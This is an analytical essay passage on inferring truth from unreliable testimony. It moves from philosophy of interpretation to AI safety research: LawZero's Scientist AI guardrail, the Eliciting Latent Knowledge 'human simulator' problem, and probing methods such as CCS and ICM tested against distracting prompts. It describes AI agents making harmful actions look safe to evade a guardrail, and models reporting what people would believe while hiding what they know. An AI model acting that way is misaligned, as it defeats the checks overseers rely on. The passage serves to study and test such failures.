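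*JuryProbe* (2026) gives examples of the same kind with AI judges. In one, three judges accepted that the film *Pacific Rim* came out on July 14, 2013, but all three rejected the claim when given a trusted reference with the date July 12. The reference has to be right, however. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) warns that if the people who build a reference set share the judges' biases, corrections based on it will be wrong without anyone noticing. An assayer with a faulty kit could confirm the lore in the same way.

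Even perfect assays do not solve one of the earlier problems. Gold and glod differ only over pyrite that nobody ever tests, so assays can show that the latent variable is not the lore, but not that it is gold rather than glod. To apply the results to untested lumps, the model already needs some preference for gold over glod.

### Goals and errors of reasoning

A statistical model needs more than a general preference for simple explanations before it can call testimony mistaken. In AI research, this argument goes back to Armstrong and Mindermann (2017). *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* considers inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer what people want from what they do.

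They suppose we already know a person's policy, a complete account of what she would do in every situation. We want to explain it with a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation according to how much she wants to take it, and a planner, which turns her goals into actions and includes her biases and lapses. A planner and a reward function are compatible with her policy if the planner, given that reward function, produces the policy.

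Every reward function belongs to some compatible pair, because a planner could ignore the reward function and always produce the same policy. Suppose a chess player loses her queen because she didn't notice a bishop. The table gives the obvious explanation, followed by three that Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate.

| What she wants | How she chooses | Her mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| To win | Sensibly, but she sometimes misses a threat | A few, including this one |
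| Nothing in particular | She makes these moves whatever she wants | None |
| To make exactly the moves she makes | She picks what she wants most | None |
| To avoid exactly the moves she makes | She picks what she wants least | Every move |

All four predict the same moves. Armstrong and Mindermann measure each pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying a compatible pair's planner to its reward function yields the policy, so the pair's program cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. The degenerate pairs add only an instruction or two to the policy's program, so they are among the simplest compatible pairs.

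The sensible explanation is probably longer, because it needs information about which of her actions are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which irrelevant numbers change what people will pay for something. An explanation has to specify how much of each price is due to the bias, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They offer this part of the argument as a conjecture, since they have no formal definition of a sensible explanation.

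Their other result doesn't depend on the conjecture. For any compatible pair, reversing all the rewards and how the planner responds to them gives a new pair that predicts the same behaviour and is about equally simple. For example, a player who wants to win and usually plays well becomes one who wants to lose and usually fails. This resembles the swap of true and false for the three witnesses, and Lewis's swap of two worlds' credences and values.

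The argument assumes a reasonable programming language. In a contrived one, the program for the sensible pair could be as short as "0". Lewis dealt with a similar trick by requiring the basic predicates to refer to natural properties, but his remedy probably won't help here. Reversing a sign and picking the best option are simple instructions in any ordinary language, and the degenerate explanations don't need to mention anything like grue.

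A chess player's admission that she missed the bishop doesn't prove that she made a mistake. What she says is part of her policy, so under a degenerate explanation she could have wanted to say those words. An interpreter can treat the admission as evidence of a mistake only by assuming that people's second thoughts are usually better than their first.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. We cannot learn these from behaviour alone. They note that people often agree about who is being irrational, and infer that people already share some of these assumptions. Such assumptions are very close to Lewis's sophisticated charity. The result therefore supports the indirect route, which requires both a measure of simplicity and a view about what it is reasonable to think and want.

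### What later results add

People's goals are difficult to infer even when they reason well. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) observe that different goals can lead to the same best course of action. They also expect every practical model of how goals produce behaviour to be somewhat wrong. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the study of this ambiguity from an agent's goals to its beliefs about how the world works.

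*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares the assumptions that economists and AI researchers make to get a definite answer. If a person has two possible actions in each of two situations, her behaviour gives us two numbers, the probability that she chooses a particular action in each situation. Rawat and Rust count eleven numbers in a full description of her goals, her beliefs about what her actions lead to, and her patience.

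Economists often reduce the number of unknowns by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs about what will happen match the actual probabilities. This assumption is a crude mathematical form of charity. It makes people's goals easier to infer, but it rules out mistaken beliefs about consequences.

If we know the goal, we can let the beliefs vary instead. Rawat and Rust cite a 2025 study in which Anderson and colleagues examined how professional tennis players choose where to aim each serve. The researchers assumed that the server wants only to win the game, and they restricted the form that the server's beliefs could take. They could then estimate how each player thought the direction of a serve affected the chance of winning, and those beliefs could be false.

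Our inferences also depend on how we assume people go wrong. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider people who are still finding out what they like, such as a film viewer trying different genres. If we assume only that the viewer's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero, we can learn which genre she likes best, but they prove that no method is guaranteed to recover how much more she likes it than the others. We can recover this if we assume that she chooses better options more often, according to a fixed formula, and that her estimates of what she likes approach the truth.

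### Translation without a dictionary

An interpreter of an unknown language has even less evidence than the statistician with three witnesses, who knows which questions the witnesses were answering. In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) ask when we could translate whale recordings into English without any examples of correct translations. They define the correct translation as the one a mermaid fluent in both languages would give.

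The method needs a limited family of possible translators, one of which must be correct, and a prior, which gives each English message a probability based on its plausibility. A language model can supply the prior. For example, GPT-3 assigned "The calf nursed from its mother" more than 1,000 times the probability of the same sentence with "father". The method tries every translator in the family on the recordings and keeps the one whose translations are most plausible overall.

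They illustrate this with Welsh and English sentences about which animals eat which. One of the three Welsh sentences is "bwytaodd siarc siarc", and the only English sentence that repeats an animal is "sharks eat sharks", so "siarc" probably means shark. In "bwytaodd siarc eog", "eog" then probably means salmon, because sharks eat salmon in the only other English sentence about them. In the remaining Welsh sentence, the salmon eat "bennog", so "bennog" probably means herring.

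This works only if a word has the same meaning every time. With nine animals in one language and ten in the other, there are 3,628,800 ways to translate animal by animal. If we could translate each of the 81 possible sentences separately into any of 100 sentences, there would be 10¹⁶² ways. Picking out one translator takes about 22 bits of information in the smaller family and about 538 in the larger.

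Goldwasser and colleagues show why these numbers matter in another model, in which both languages exclude some of the same messages as nonsense, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow". The error of the chosen translator is at most a constant times this quantity:

log |Θ| / (α × min(m, |T|))

The numerator is the number of bits needed to pick a translator from the family Θ. In the denominator, α is the share of messages excluded as nonsense, m is the number of recordings, and |T| measures how many different messages the speakers have. A larger family therefore needs more recordings and a richer language.

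The prior helps because one mistranslation tends to make others necessary. Suppose a whale reports that it has been to the reef and saw many turtles there. If a translator replaces "reef" with "ocean basin" throughout, GPT-3 assigns the resulting message about a thousandth of the probability, presumably because turtles don't live at such depths. He could reinterpret "turtle" too, but then he would have to make sense of everything else the whales say about turtles. The prospector's second interpreter could always make the next change, because he didn't have to choose from a limited family or produce plausible messages.

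Plausible messages may still be false. The theory requires only that the prior never give a correct translation a probability of zero. If a prior excluded every false message, it would give zero probability to the correct translation of a whale's mistake, and the method would then reject the correct translator. To translate speakers who are sometimes wrong, we have to allow for their errors in advance.

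The theory doesn't guarantee perfect translation. If two animals have the same relations to all the others, swapping their names changes nothing, as in the permutation arguments. Goldwasser and colleagues also consider two beings who talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural. They tested the theory on artificial languages, so their results don't yet show whether whale calls are rich enough to translate.

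### Which assumptions do the work of eligibility and charity?

Each of the three problems requires assumptions that limit what speakers could be talking about (eligibility) and assumptions about the speakers themselves (charity).

| Problem | In place of eligibility | In place of charity |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable witnesses | One latent variable lies behind all the answers, and errors are independent | Most witnesses do better than chance |
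| Goals and mistakes | Goals and beliefs take a limited range of forms | People want likely things and pursue them fairly sensibly |
| Translation | The correct translator belongs to a limited family | Speakers mostly send plausible messages |

Without the assumptions in the middle column, the candidates would shatter the data, meaning that any set of answers would have an explanation on which nobody was wrong. But these assumptions don't do everything Lewis wanted from eligibility. He ranked candidates by how natural they are, and would have preferred gold to whatever the local lore calls gold. The witness model gives no reason to prefer gold, because a single latent variable with independent errors describes the lore equally well.

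The model couldn't apply Lewis's ranking even if we added it, because its only data are yes-or-no answers. It would also need information about the lumps themselves, such as their density and reaction to acid. Whether a lump is gold helps explain these properties as well as what people say about it, while the lore explains only what people say.

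## How would the Scientist AI infer that people are wrong?

A model that learned from measurements and from claims on every subject would have more evidence than the witness model about who is mistaken. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for such a model, called the Scientist AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the project at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, researchers were still building the system in November 2026.

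The main component of the Scientist AI, the Predictor, would take a statement and estimate the probability that it is true. Ordinary language models instead learn to predict the next word of a text, so they learn what people would say. The Predictor's training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability we get by starting from a prior and updating on all the data. The prior covers causal models, which are sets of equations for how each fact depends on other facts and on chance. It could, for example, give higher probability to models with shorter descriptions.

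### Recording who said what

Before training, a process called contextualization sorts the data into two kinds of record. A communication act records that someone asserted or uttered something, with the source, place and date. A factual observation is a measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement, and has its own syntax. Anything else becomes a communication act by default. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues give the example of Ptolemy in *The Scientist AI*. He wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth, which is false, but a model can safely learn the true fact that he wrote it.

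The Scientist AI also uses factual syntax for hypotheses, which are latent variables whose probability the Predictor has to estimate.

It isn't always clear which claims count as factual observations. In the recorded talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio counts even the claims in scientific papers as communication acts. Yet Bengio and colleagues give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact, and LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" among its factual statements. People inferred both from measurements, and neither is a measurement or a proof. This matters because the posterior treats every factual observation as certain. If a second-century astronomer had prepared the data by this looser standard, he would have entered Ptolemy's theory as a fact, and no later evidence could have counted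 against it.

Bengio and colleagues expect rare errors of this kind and recommend checks on data quality. They state what contextualization must achieve but do not give a finished algorithm for it.

### The Flat Earth record

One example comes from the Flat Earth Society, whose FAQ stated in 2025 that "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s²". On this theory, things seem to fall because the ground rises to meet them. Contextualization turns the sentence into a communication act, so the Predictor learns only that the FAQ made this claim.

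The Predictor then has to explain why the FAQ claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. A second component, the Explainer, proposes latent statements that might help explain it, and the Predictor assigns a probability to each. The Explainer might propose that the society's members are committed to a flat Earth and need to explain why things fall. Under Requirement 4.6, it must also propose the claim itself. A variable meant to represent whether the asserted claim is true is called a factual latent.

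Bayes' rule then relates the assertion to the claim:

odds of the claim after the record = odds before × P(record | claim true) / P(record | claim false)

The odds before the record is considered depend on the rest of the data. Dropping a stone doesn't distinguish a round Earth from a flat disc accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s², because the stone would fall the same way on both. But instruments measure about 9.78 m/s² at the equator and 9.83 at the poles, while a disc accelerating as one piece would give the same figure everywhere. A flat-Earther can add another force to explain the difference, but this lengthens the causal model and lowers its prior probability.

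Suppose these measurements leave the claim with odds of one in a million. If twenty people independently made the claim, and each was twice as likely to make it if it was true than if it was false, the odds would rise by a factor of 2²⁰, to just over even. If all twenty had copied the FAQ, the odds would only double, to two in a million. If the society would have published the claim whether or not it was true, the odds would not change. Fornasiere and colleagues therefore expect that flooding the internet with the claim would teach the model more about the people who make it, without necessarily making the claim seem more probable.

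Bengio similarly explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast that many people may say the Earth is flat because they belong to a group that shares a false belief, for psychological and cultural reasons. Explaining an error by the speakers' circumstances resembles sophisticated charity.

In the same interview, Bengio said that the data cont ​ain no ground truth for most topics we would like to ask about, such as history or what people want. Requirement 4.6 is meant for these topics. Without it, the Predictor could explain what people say by what other people say, and might never learn to estimate whether any of it is true. The requirement forces the model to give the claim a probability, which may be very low.

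### What makes the variable mean truth?

Requirement 4.6 specifies what the latent variable is called, and Putnam showed that calling something true doesn't make it so. Bengio explains that a variable in classical machine learning gets its meaning from observed examples, while one in the Scientist AI gets it from the words that name it. But the network still has to learn what those words stand for. Bengio and colleagues accept that wording alone is not enough, and offer three further premises.

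Remark 4.7 is about simplicity. The words "the Earth is flat" occur in the name of the factual latent and in the content of every communication act that makes the claim. The claim also has paraphrases and translations, and it is logically related to many other sentences. The shortest description of the data should therefore use one shared meaning for all of these. If the latent had a hidden meaning of its own, the model would need a longer description and would have to "earn back" this penalty by predicting the data better.

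Assumption 4.10 is that, given enough data, factual latents will be central to the most probable causal models. Bengio and colleagues argue that people's beliefs are generally caused by the state of the world, so a model that includes the facts should predict assertions better than one that includes only other assertions. One fact can also explain what many people say in different contexts. For example, the fact that a compound is poisonous can explain a warning label, a hospital report and a chemist's lecture.

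Assumption 4.11 is that, given enough data and computation, the Predictor will not confidently rule out the intended reading of a statement unless the data prove that reading wrong. If a statement remains ambiguous, the Predictor's answer should reflect that uncertainty.

Together these premises play the role that eligibility plays for Lewis. Remark 4.7 balances simplicity against fit, as the scores for the prospector did. Assumption 4.10 favours facts about the world over facts about speech, and Assumption 4.11 keeps the ordinary meaning among the candidates. The argument for Assumption 4.10 also relies partly on charity, because it assumes that people's beliefs depend on how things are.

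The prior matters most for statements that nobody could ever check. Suppose two causal models match on everything observable but differ on what a dead king intended. No amount of data could favor one over the other, as with Lewis's swapped worlds, so the choice between them depends on the prior.

The Scientist AI would describe its hypotheses in natural language, mathematics and code, so "green" is short partly because English has a word for it. Unlike Lewis's, this standard of simplicity depends on human habits, which may be an advantage for a system that has to understand human questions. But English also has short phrases for what people believe and for what an expert would say, which are the more serious rivals to truth.

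Bengio and colleagues offer informal arguments for their assumptions and say that anyone who builds the system should test those assumptions. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the safety case a formal argument that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. Asked which part of the plan might prove hardest, Bengio said that the meaning of the latent variables might drift. He had arguments that it shouldn't, but said he couldn't "completely rule out" the possibility.

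### Three rivals to truth

The table compares three things other than truth that the variable named "x is true" could stand for. The first is a gerrymandered property that matches the truth for claims that somebody eventually checks and reverses it for all others. The second is what people of the time believed, and the third is what a careful human judge would conclude from the available evidence.

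| Claim | Truth | Gerrymandered variable | Belief of the time | Careful judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ptolemy: the Sun revolves around the Earth | false | false | true | false |
| Prospectors: lump 8 is gold (it is pyrite, and nobody tests it) | false | true | true | false |
| Dealers: this bar is gold (it is a perfect-looking fake, and nobody tests it) | false | true | true | true |

The judge gets lump 8 right because he notices that it is too light for its size. The fake bar has the right weight and colour and comes with convincing papers, so he has no reason to doubt it.

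The description-length penalty is effective against the gerrymandered variable. People are usually right about ordinary matters that nobody checks, such as what they had for breakfast, so a variable that reversed the truth of these claims would predict assertions badly. The model could restore the fit by also assuming that people are usually wrong about whatever nobody checks. It would then predict the data exactly as well as a model that uses truth, but would need two extra clauses, one for the reversal and one for the assumption. If each clause takes ten bits, the model's prior probability is lower than the simpler model's by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million, and no evidence can narrow the gap because both models predict the data equally well.

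Bengio and colleagues also require every future event to follow a causal mechanism that already operated in the past. This excludes a law of nature that changes on a certain date, as in some versions of grue, unless the mechanism includes the date as an input.

### What people of the time believed

What people believed at the time isn't a gerrymandered category, since historians use it to explain what people did. People's beliefs also predict their assertions better than the truth does. For example, Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth because he believed it.

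We can estimate how strong this rival is using the three prospectors who learned the same faulty lore. Suppose a model stores one yes or no for each lump, uses it to predict the prospectors' answers and the result of an assay, and treats the prospectors' errors as independent. If an answer or assay result differs from the stored value with probability e, recording it takes −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂ (1 − e) bits on average. The following totals use the earlier error rates and assume perfect assays.

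| What the stored value means | Bits for the three answers | Bits for an assay |
|---|---|---|
| The lump is gold | 2.72 | 0 |
| The lore calls it gold | 2.16 | 0.72 |

The lore shortens the description by 0.56 bits for every lump and lengthens it by 0.72 bits for every assay, so it gives the shorter description unless someone assays more than about 77% of the lumps. On most subjects, people make far more assertions than measurements. A model with only one variable per claim would therefore tend to use that variable to represent what people believe.

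The Scientist AI's model can include one variable for what a lump is made of and another for the lore about it. The lump's composition explains its assay result and its glitter, the glitter explains the lore, and the lore explains what the prospectors say. If Assumption 4.10 is right, models like this will become the most probable. But the model still has to attach the name "this lump is gold" to one of the two variables, and a model can contain the facts but attach their names to people's beliefs.

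Factual observations are the best evidence about which variable a name refers to. Suppose everyone in a district believes that a lump is gold, but an assayer finds that it is pyrite. The data then include a statement, in factual syntax, that the lump is not gold. This statement would be false if the variable stood for local belief. Factual records also settle which value of a variable means true and which means false, which witnesses' answers alone could not settle.

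Writers often say that people used to believe something and were wrong, which is also evidence that statements describe the world rather than what people believe. If "the Sun revolves around the Earth" meant that people of the time believed it, nobody could truly say that Ptolemy's contemporaries believed it and it was false. Treating the sentence as a report of belief also requires a separate variable for each period, since Ptolemy's contemporaries and ours disagree. A single variable is enough if it represents whether the sentence is true, and the model can then explain the change in belief by the invention of telescopes and better theories.

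This evidence is weaker when everyone currently shares an error and nobody has measured anything relevant, because the data then contain neither a retraction nor a contrary observation. A patched variable could mean truth for the kinds of claim that people measure and common opinion for everything else. Suppose the patch adds 40 bits to the description length but makes each assertion 1% more probable. It would make up for the added length after about 2,800 assertions, which is very few for a model that learns from the internet. The patch gains nothing if the model already has a separate variable for common opinion, because that variable makes the same predictions. The argument against the patch therefore depends on Assumption 4.10, and is weakest on topics where people's opinions have little to do with the facts.

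### The human simulator

A careful judge's verdicts are harder to rule out as an alternative to the truth. The judge believes the assayer, knows that Ptolemy was wrong, and gives the same verdict on a sentence and its translation. These verdicts differ from the truth only where the available evidence would mislead a careful person.

The worry comes from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. A thief could steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI may have worked out that the diamond is gone, so people train it to answer questions about what happened. They train it on cases where they are sure of the answer.

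It could learn to answer these questions in two ways. One is to translate what its own model implies about the diamond into English. The other, which the report calls a human simulator, is to work out what a person watching the video would think and say that. Both methods give the right answer in every training case, because people chose cases where they knew the truth. When the thief uses the picture, only the first method gives the correct answer, that the diamond is gone.

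The Scientist AI avoids one cause of this problem, since nobody rewards it for answers people approve of. Training on measurements also gives it some reason to do better than a human judge. Suppose the weights and origins of a hundred thousand lumps contain a faint pattern that predicts the assay results but is too complicated for any person to notice. A Predictor that used the pattern would fit the data better than one that assigned the same probabilities as a careful judge. So for claims that people often measure, training discourages the Predictor from simply imitating a human judge.

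The Predictor could still use the judge's verdict for claims that nobody measures, such as what the dead king intended. The penalty for this exception may be small, because the Predictor already needs a good model of human judgement to predict what people write, and contextualization has already marked which kinds of claim come with measurements. The rule based on truth is simpler, but nobody has calculated how much shorter its description would be.

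Bengio and colleagues consider a similar objection, that factual syntax may not generalise to subjects where the model has seen only communication acts. They reply that Requirement 4.6 gives the Predictor practice with factual syntax on every subject. But this practice consists of explaining what people said, and a variable that stands for a careful judge's verdict can explain that very well. The reply therefore also depends on Assumptions 4.10 and 4.11, which Bengio and colleagues acknowledge need testing.

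They also say their design only partly meets the challenge of eliciting latent knowledge. The Explainer has to state the latent claims behind a prediction in natural language, and the Predictor has to give each one a probability, so people can inspect the reasoning and catch explanations that don't support their conclusions. They concede that the network may contain beliefs it cannot express this way. A human simulator is a further difficulty, because it would give explanations that convince a careful person.

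Bengio argues that even the worst case would be acceptable. In that case, the Predictor would report only what humans would say can be deduced, even when it knows more. An answer of "unknown" would then tell us little, but we could still trust its confident answers. This is a good argument about theorems and other claims that follow from the data, because a careful judge who waits for a proof will rarely accept a false claim. It doesn't cover the fake bar, because a careful judge would be confident that the bar is gold even though nothing in the evidence proves it.

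### Would a wrong meaning be dangerous?

LawZero wants to use the Predictor as a guardrail that estimates whether another AI agent's action would cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. A human simulator would fail in the cases that matter most, because if an agent had made a harmful action look safe to careful people, the simulator would rate it as safe too.

Bengio and colleagues argue that isolated mistakes about meaning are not very dangerous, because serious harm usually requires many errors that fit together. In their example, a chatbot damages the mental health of 100 users over 100 critical turns each, and the guardrail has to miss all 10,000 turns. If each miss had a 1% chance and the misses were independent, the probability of this would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They add that their theorem doesn't assume independence. This matters because a human simulator's misses may not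 be independent. If the chatbot's replies looked harmless to people, a single wrong meaning could cause all 10,000 misses. The relevant probability would then be that of the wrong meaning, which could be far higher than 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

Assumption 4.11 provides a better defence. If the data leave the meaning of "harm" open, the Predictor should give some weight to each reading. Suppose an action has a 90% chance of being harmful on the intended reading, but only a 1% chance if "harmful" means what a careful judge would call harmful. If the two readings have equal weight, the Predictor estimates the risk at about 45% and the guardrail blocks the action. If the intended reading has a weight of only 1%, the estimate falls to about 2%. So the guardrail is cautious only if the intended reading keeps enough weight, which again depends on the prior.

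### How could anyone test for it?

Bengio and colleagues propose testing their premises by checking whether the Predictor gives the same answer to paraphrases and translations, respects contradictions and entailments, and distinguishes "x is true" from "someone said x". These tests would expose most gerrymandered meanings, and the last should catch a Predictor that treats every assertion as true. But a human simulator would pass them all, because the careful judge it simulates is consistent and knows that people say false things.

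Bengio also suggested checking that the latent variables mean what an ordinary language model would take them to mean. This could reveal a strange drift in meaning. But ordinary language models learn from what people write, so their answers might match a variable that stood for a careful person's verdict even better than one that stood for the truth.

A more useful test would use cases where human judges get the facts wrong. Researchers could remove all the assay results for one mining district from the training data, but leave in the faint pattern of weights and origins. The Predictor and human experts would then use the same data to classify the district's lumps as gold or not. If the Predictor matched the hidden assays where the experts were wrong, it would not be simulating the experts, at least about gold. If it repeated their mistakes, it might be a human simulator, or it might have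 failed to find the pattern. To tell which, researchers could look inside the network for signs that it represented the right answer but didn't output it, as others have tried with ordinary language models.

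## Do trained language models separate what is true from what is said?

A language model can learn much about the world from text and still repeat a popular mistake. If the network represents the truth internally, researchers might be able to find it there without relying on the model's answers. They would first have to decide which of the network's many features means "true". This is the interpreter's problem again, but here the evidence is the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text.

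### Searching for truth by consistency

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, hoped to identify the feature that represents truth by its logical consistency, since truth obeys consistency rules that they expected few other features to obey. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), writes out a question such as "Are cats mammals?" twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". The language model reads both versions, and a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input, gives each version a probability of being true. To stop the probe from just detecting the last word, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" activation from the activation for each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No".

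Nobody gives the probe any correct answers. Training only makes the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible over all the questions:

loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalises a probe that gives both versions a probability of 0.5.

CCS was right 71.2% of the time, averaged over ten datasets and five models, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on the correct answers. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. This did not mislead most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of the CCS probe on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the activations still contained correct answers that the model had stopped giving.

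The loss doesn't determine which of the probe's two outputs means "true", because swapping them everywhere makes no important difference to the loss. Burns and colleagues reported whichever labelling was more accurate. The witness model had the same ambiguity.

### Why any feature passes the test

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that consistency excludes far less than this. For any feature h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question has an even number of letters, one can build a probe that sets p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h.

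- In the first term, 1 − p(no) is 1 − (1 − h), which is h. The term is therefore (h − h)² = 0.
- In the second term, one of h and 1 − h is always 0, so the smaller of the two is 0.

The loss is zero, its minimum, and the probe answers "yes" exactly when h is 1. All 1,024 sets of answers about the prospector's ten lumps therefore get a perfect score, so consistency rules out as little here as it did in Putnam's argument.

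A second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. Suppose a probe gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "No" a probability of 0.2. If we replace each probability with 1 minus itself, we get 0.1 and 0.8, and the probe's answer changes from yes to no. The loss's first term changes from (0.9 − 0.8)² to (0.1 − 0.2)², and both equal 0.01. Farquhar and colleagues also corrected a bias towards low probabilities in the second term, and the corrected term stays the same. We can do this for any questions, so we can turn any probe into one that gives whatever answers we choose, with the same loss.

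The theorems allow any probe, while CCS uses a linear one, which separates the two answers with a flat boundary. That restriction may exclude very little, because a flat boundary in 1,000 dimensions can divide 1,001 points in general position into two groups in every possible way, and many of these tests have fewer questions than that. The feature that training finds then depends mostly on which one is most prominent in the activations. Prominence therefore filled the role of eligibility in selecting a feature, and nobody had shown that truth was the most prominent one.

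Farquhar and colleagues tested whether CCS probes on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones. When they added the word "Banana" or "Shed" to each prompt at random, many of the probes learned to detect the added word perfectly, and their accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. They then replaced the random words with a remark such as "Alice thinks it's positive", and the probes classified the reviews according to Alice's opinion. Because her opinions had been assigned at random, about half were wrong, and the probes misclassified those reviews.

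In a subtler version, Alice never stated an opinion about the text to be classified. The examples in the prompt showed only that she disliked capitalism and refused to classify any text as being about a company. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting values, yet almost half gave the wrong answer she would have given about companies, while the rest gave the right one. Other unsupervised methods did better on this version.

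Even "Alice's opinion" is an interpretation of what the probe found. Farquhar and colleagues note that in the film test the probe may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice. They expect the broader problem to last, because representing what different groups believe helps a model predict internet text, and those beliefs are consistent too. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposed repairing CCS by grouping similar activations and normalising each group separately. This removes some prominent distractions but doesn't identify which remaining feature is truth.

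### Reading an algorithm into an untrained network

The freedom to choose a map causes trouble for claims about algorithms as well as claims about truth. Researchers often claim that a network carries out some algorithm, and support the claim with a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. To test the map, they run the network on one input, replace part of its internal state with the corresponding part from another input, and check whether the output changes as it would under the algorithm.

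Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. They also found such maps in practice. One of their tasks is to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a coin to", where the answer is Anna. Their maps passed the replacement test 100% of the time on untrained language models with random parameters, which cannot do the task.

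Restricting maps to linear ones prevents every network from matching every algorithm, so linearity serves as the eligibility constraint here. But some networks may store information non-linearly, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. Lewis had the same difficulty balancing naturalness against fit. Complexity is still informative, because a simpler map was enough for a perfect match as training progressed. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that small networks do sometimes use non-linear representations, but that nobody had yet found a variable in a pretrained large language model that was represented only non-linearly. This gives the linear restriction some support, but the restriction doesn't single out truth, since a linear probe could also recover Alice's opinion.

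### Labels that predict one another

A more successful method replaces the bare consistency rule with a much stronger restriction. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for a set of true-or-false labels in which each label is easy for a pretrained model to predict from all the others. They call the method internal coherence maximization (ICM), and it scores a set of labels like this:

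score = α × (sum of the log probabilities of each label given the rest) − (number of contradictions)

The number α sets the balance between the two parts. The second part covers simple contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to the same sum as true. Without it, the method sometimes gives every item the same label, which is easy to predict but useless. The search starts with about eight random labels, then adds or revises one at a time, usually keeping changes that raise the score.

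Of the 1,024 ways to label ten lumps, most now score badly, because the model cannot predict the tenth label from the other nine. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) shows that this kind of coherence is the same as a short description length when the pretrained model supplies the prior. The method therefore resembles Lewis's measure of eligibility, but here a label set is eligible if it follows a concept the model has learned from human text, whether or not that concept is natural in Lewis's sense.

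The table shows the percentage of correct answers from versions of Llama 3 on four tests. A dash means Wen and colleagues gave no comparable figure.

| Test | Correct labels | Human labels | ICM labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0 | – | 90.9 | 63.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 78.1 | – | 77.0 | 67.0 |
| More helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | – | 65.5 | 68.0 | 53.0 |
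| Which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5 | 60 (people's own guesses) | 79.7 | – |

TruthfulQA tests popular belief against truth, using questions that people often get wrong in well-known ways. The labels mostly matched the truth, but many writers have corrected these mistakes, so a feature that tracked a well-read person's judgment would have done as well as one that tracked truth.

The blog posts are better evidence that a model can be more accurate than human judges. The bloggers had stated their gender, so the right answer didn't depend on the judges' opinions. If people judge about 60% of pairs correctly and the model about 80%, the model must be right in at least two thirds of the cases where they disagree. On Alpaca, by contrast, the correct answer was itself a majority vote of four people, so the method's success there shows only that it agreed with the majority more often than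 a model trained on one person's labels did.

The restriction also has a drawback. Wen and colleagues imagined someone who likes poems about the sun, and made a dataset in which the better poem is always the one containing the word "sun". ICM did no better than guessing, because this preference isn't part of what the model learned about good poetry. If we used ICM's labels to check this person's judgements, we would count many of them as mistakes, even though he had applied his own standard perfectly. Lewis allowed speakers to mean something unnatural if their use fitted it well enough, but here nobody showed the model how the labels had been used.

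### When something is more prominent than truth

ICM does well if truth is the concept that best organises the examples. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built tests in which truth is not that concept. They tested CCS, several other methods, and a method related to ICM that needs less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy.

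In one test, the model had to pick the correct solution to a mathematics problem from two options, and a character in the prompt agreed with one of them, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions usually lowered it by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The character's opinion had the largest effect, presumably because it was the most prominent.

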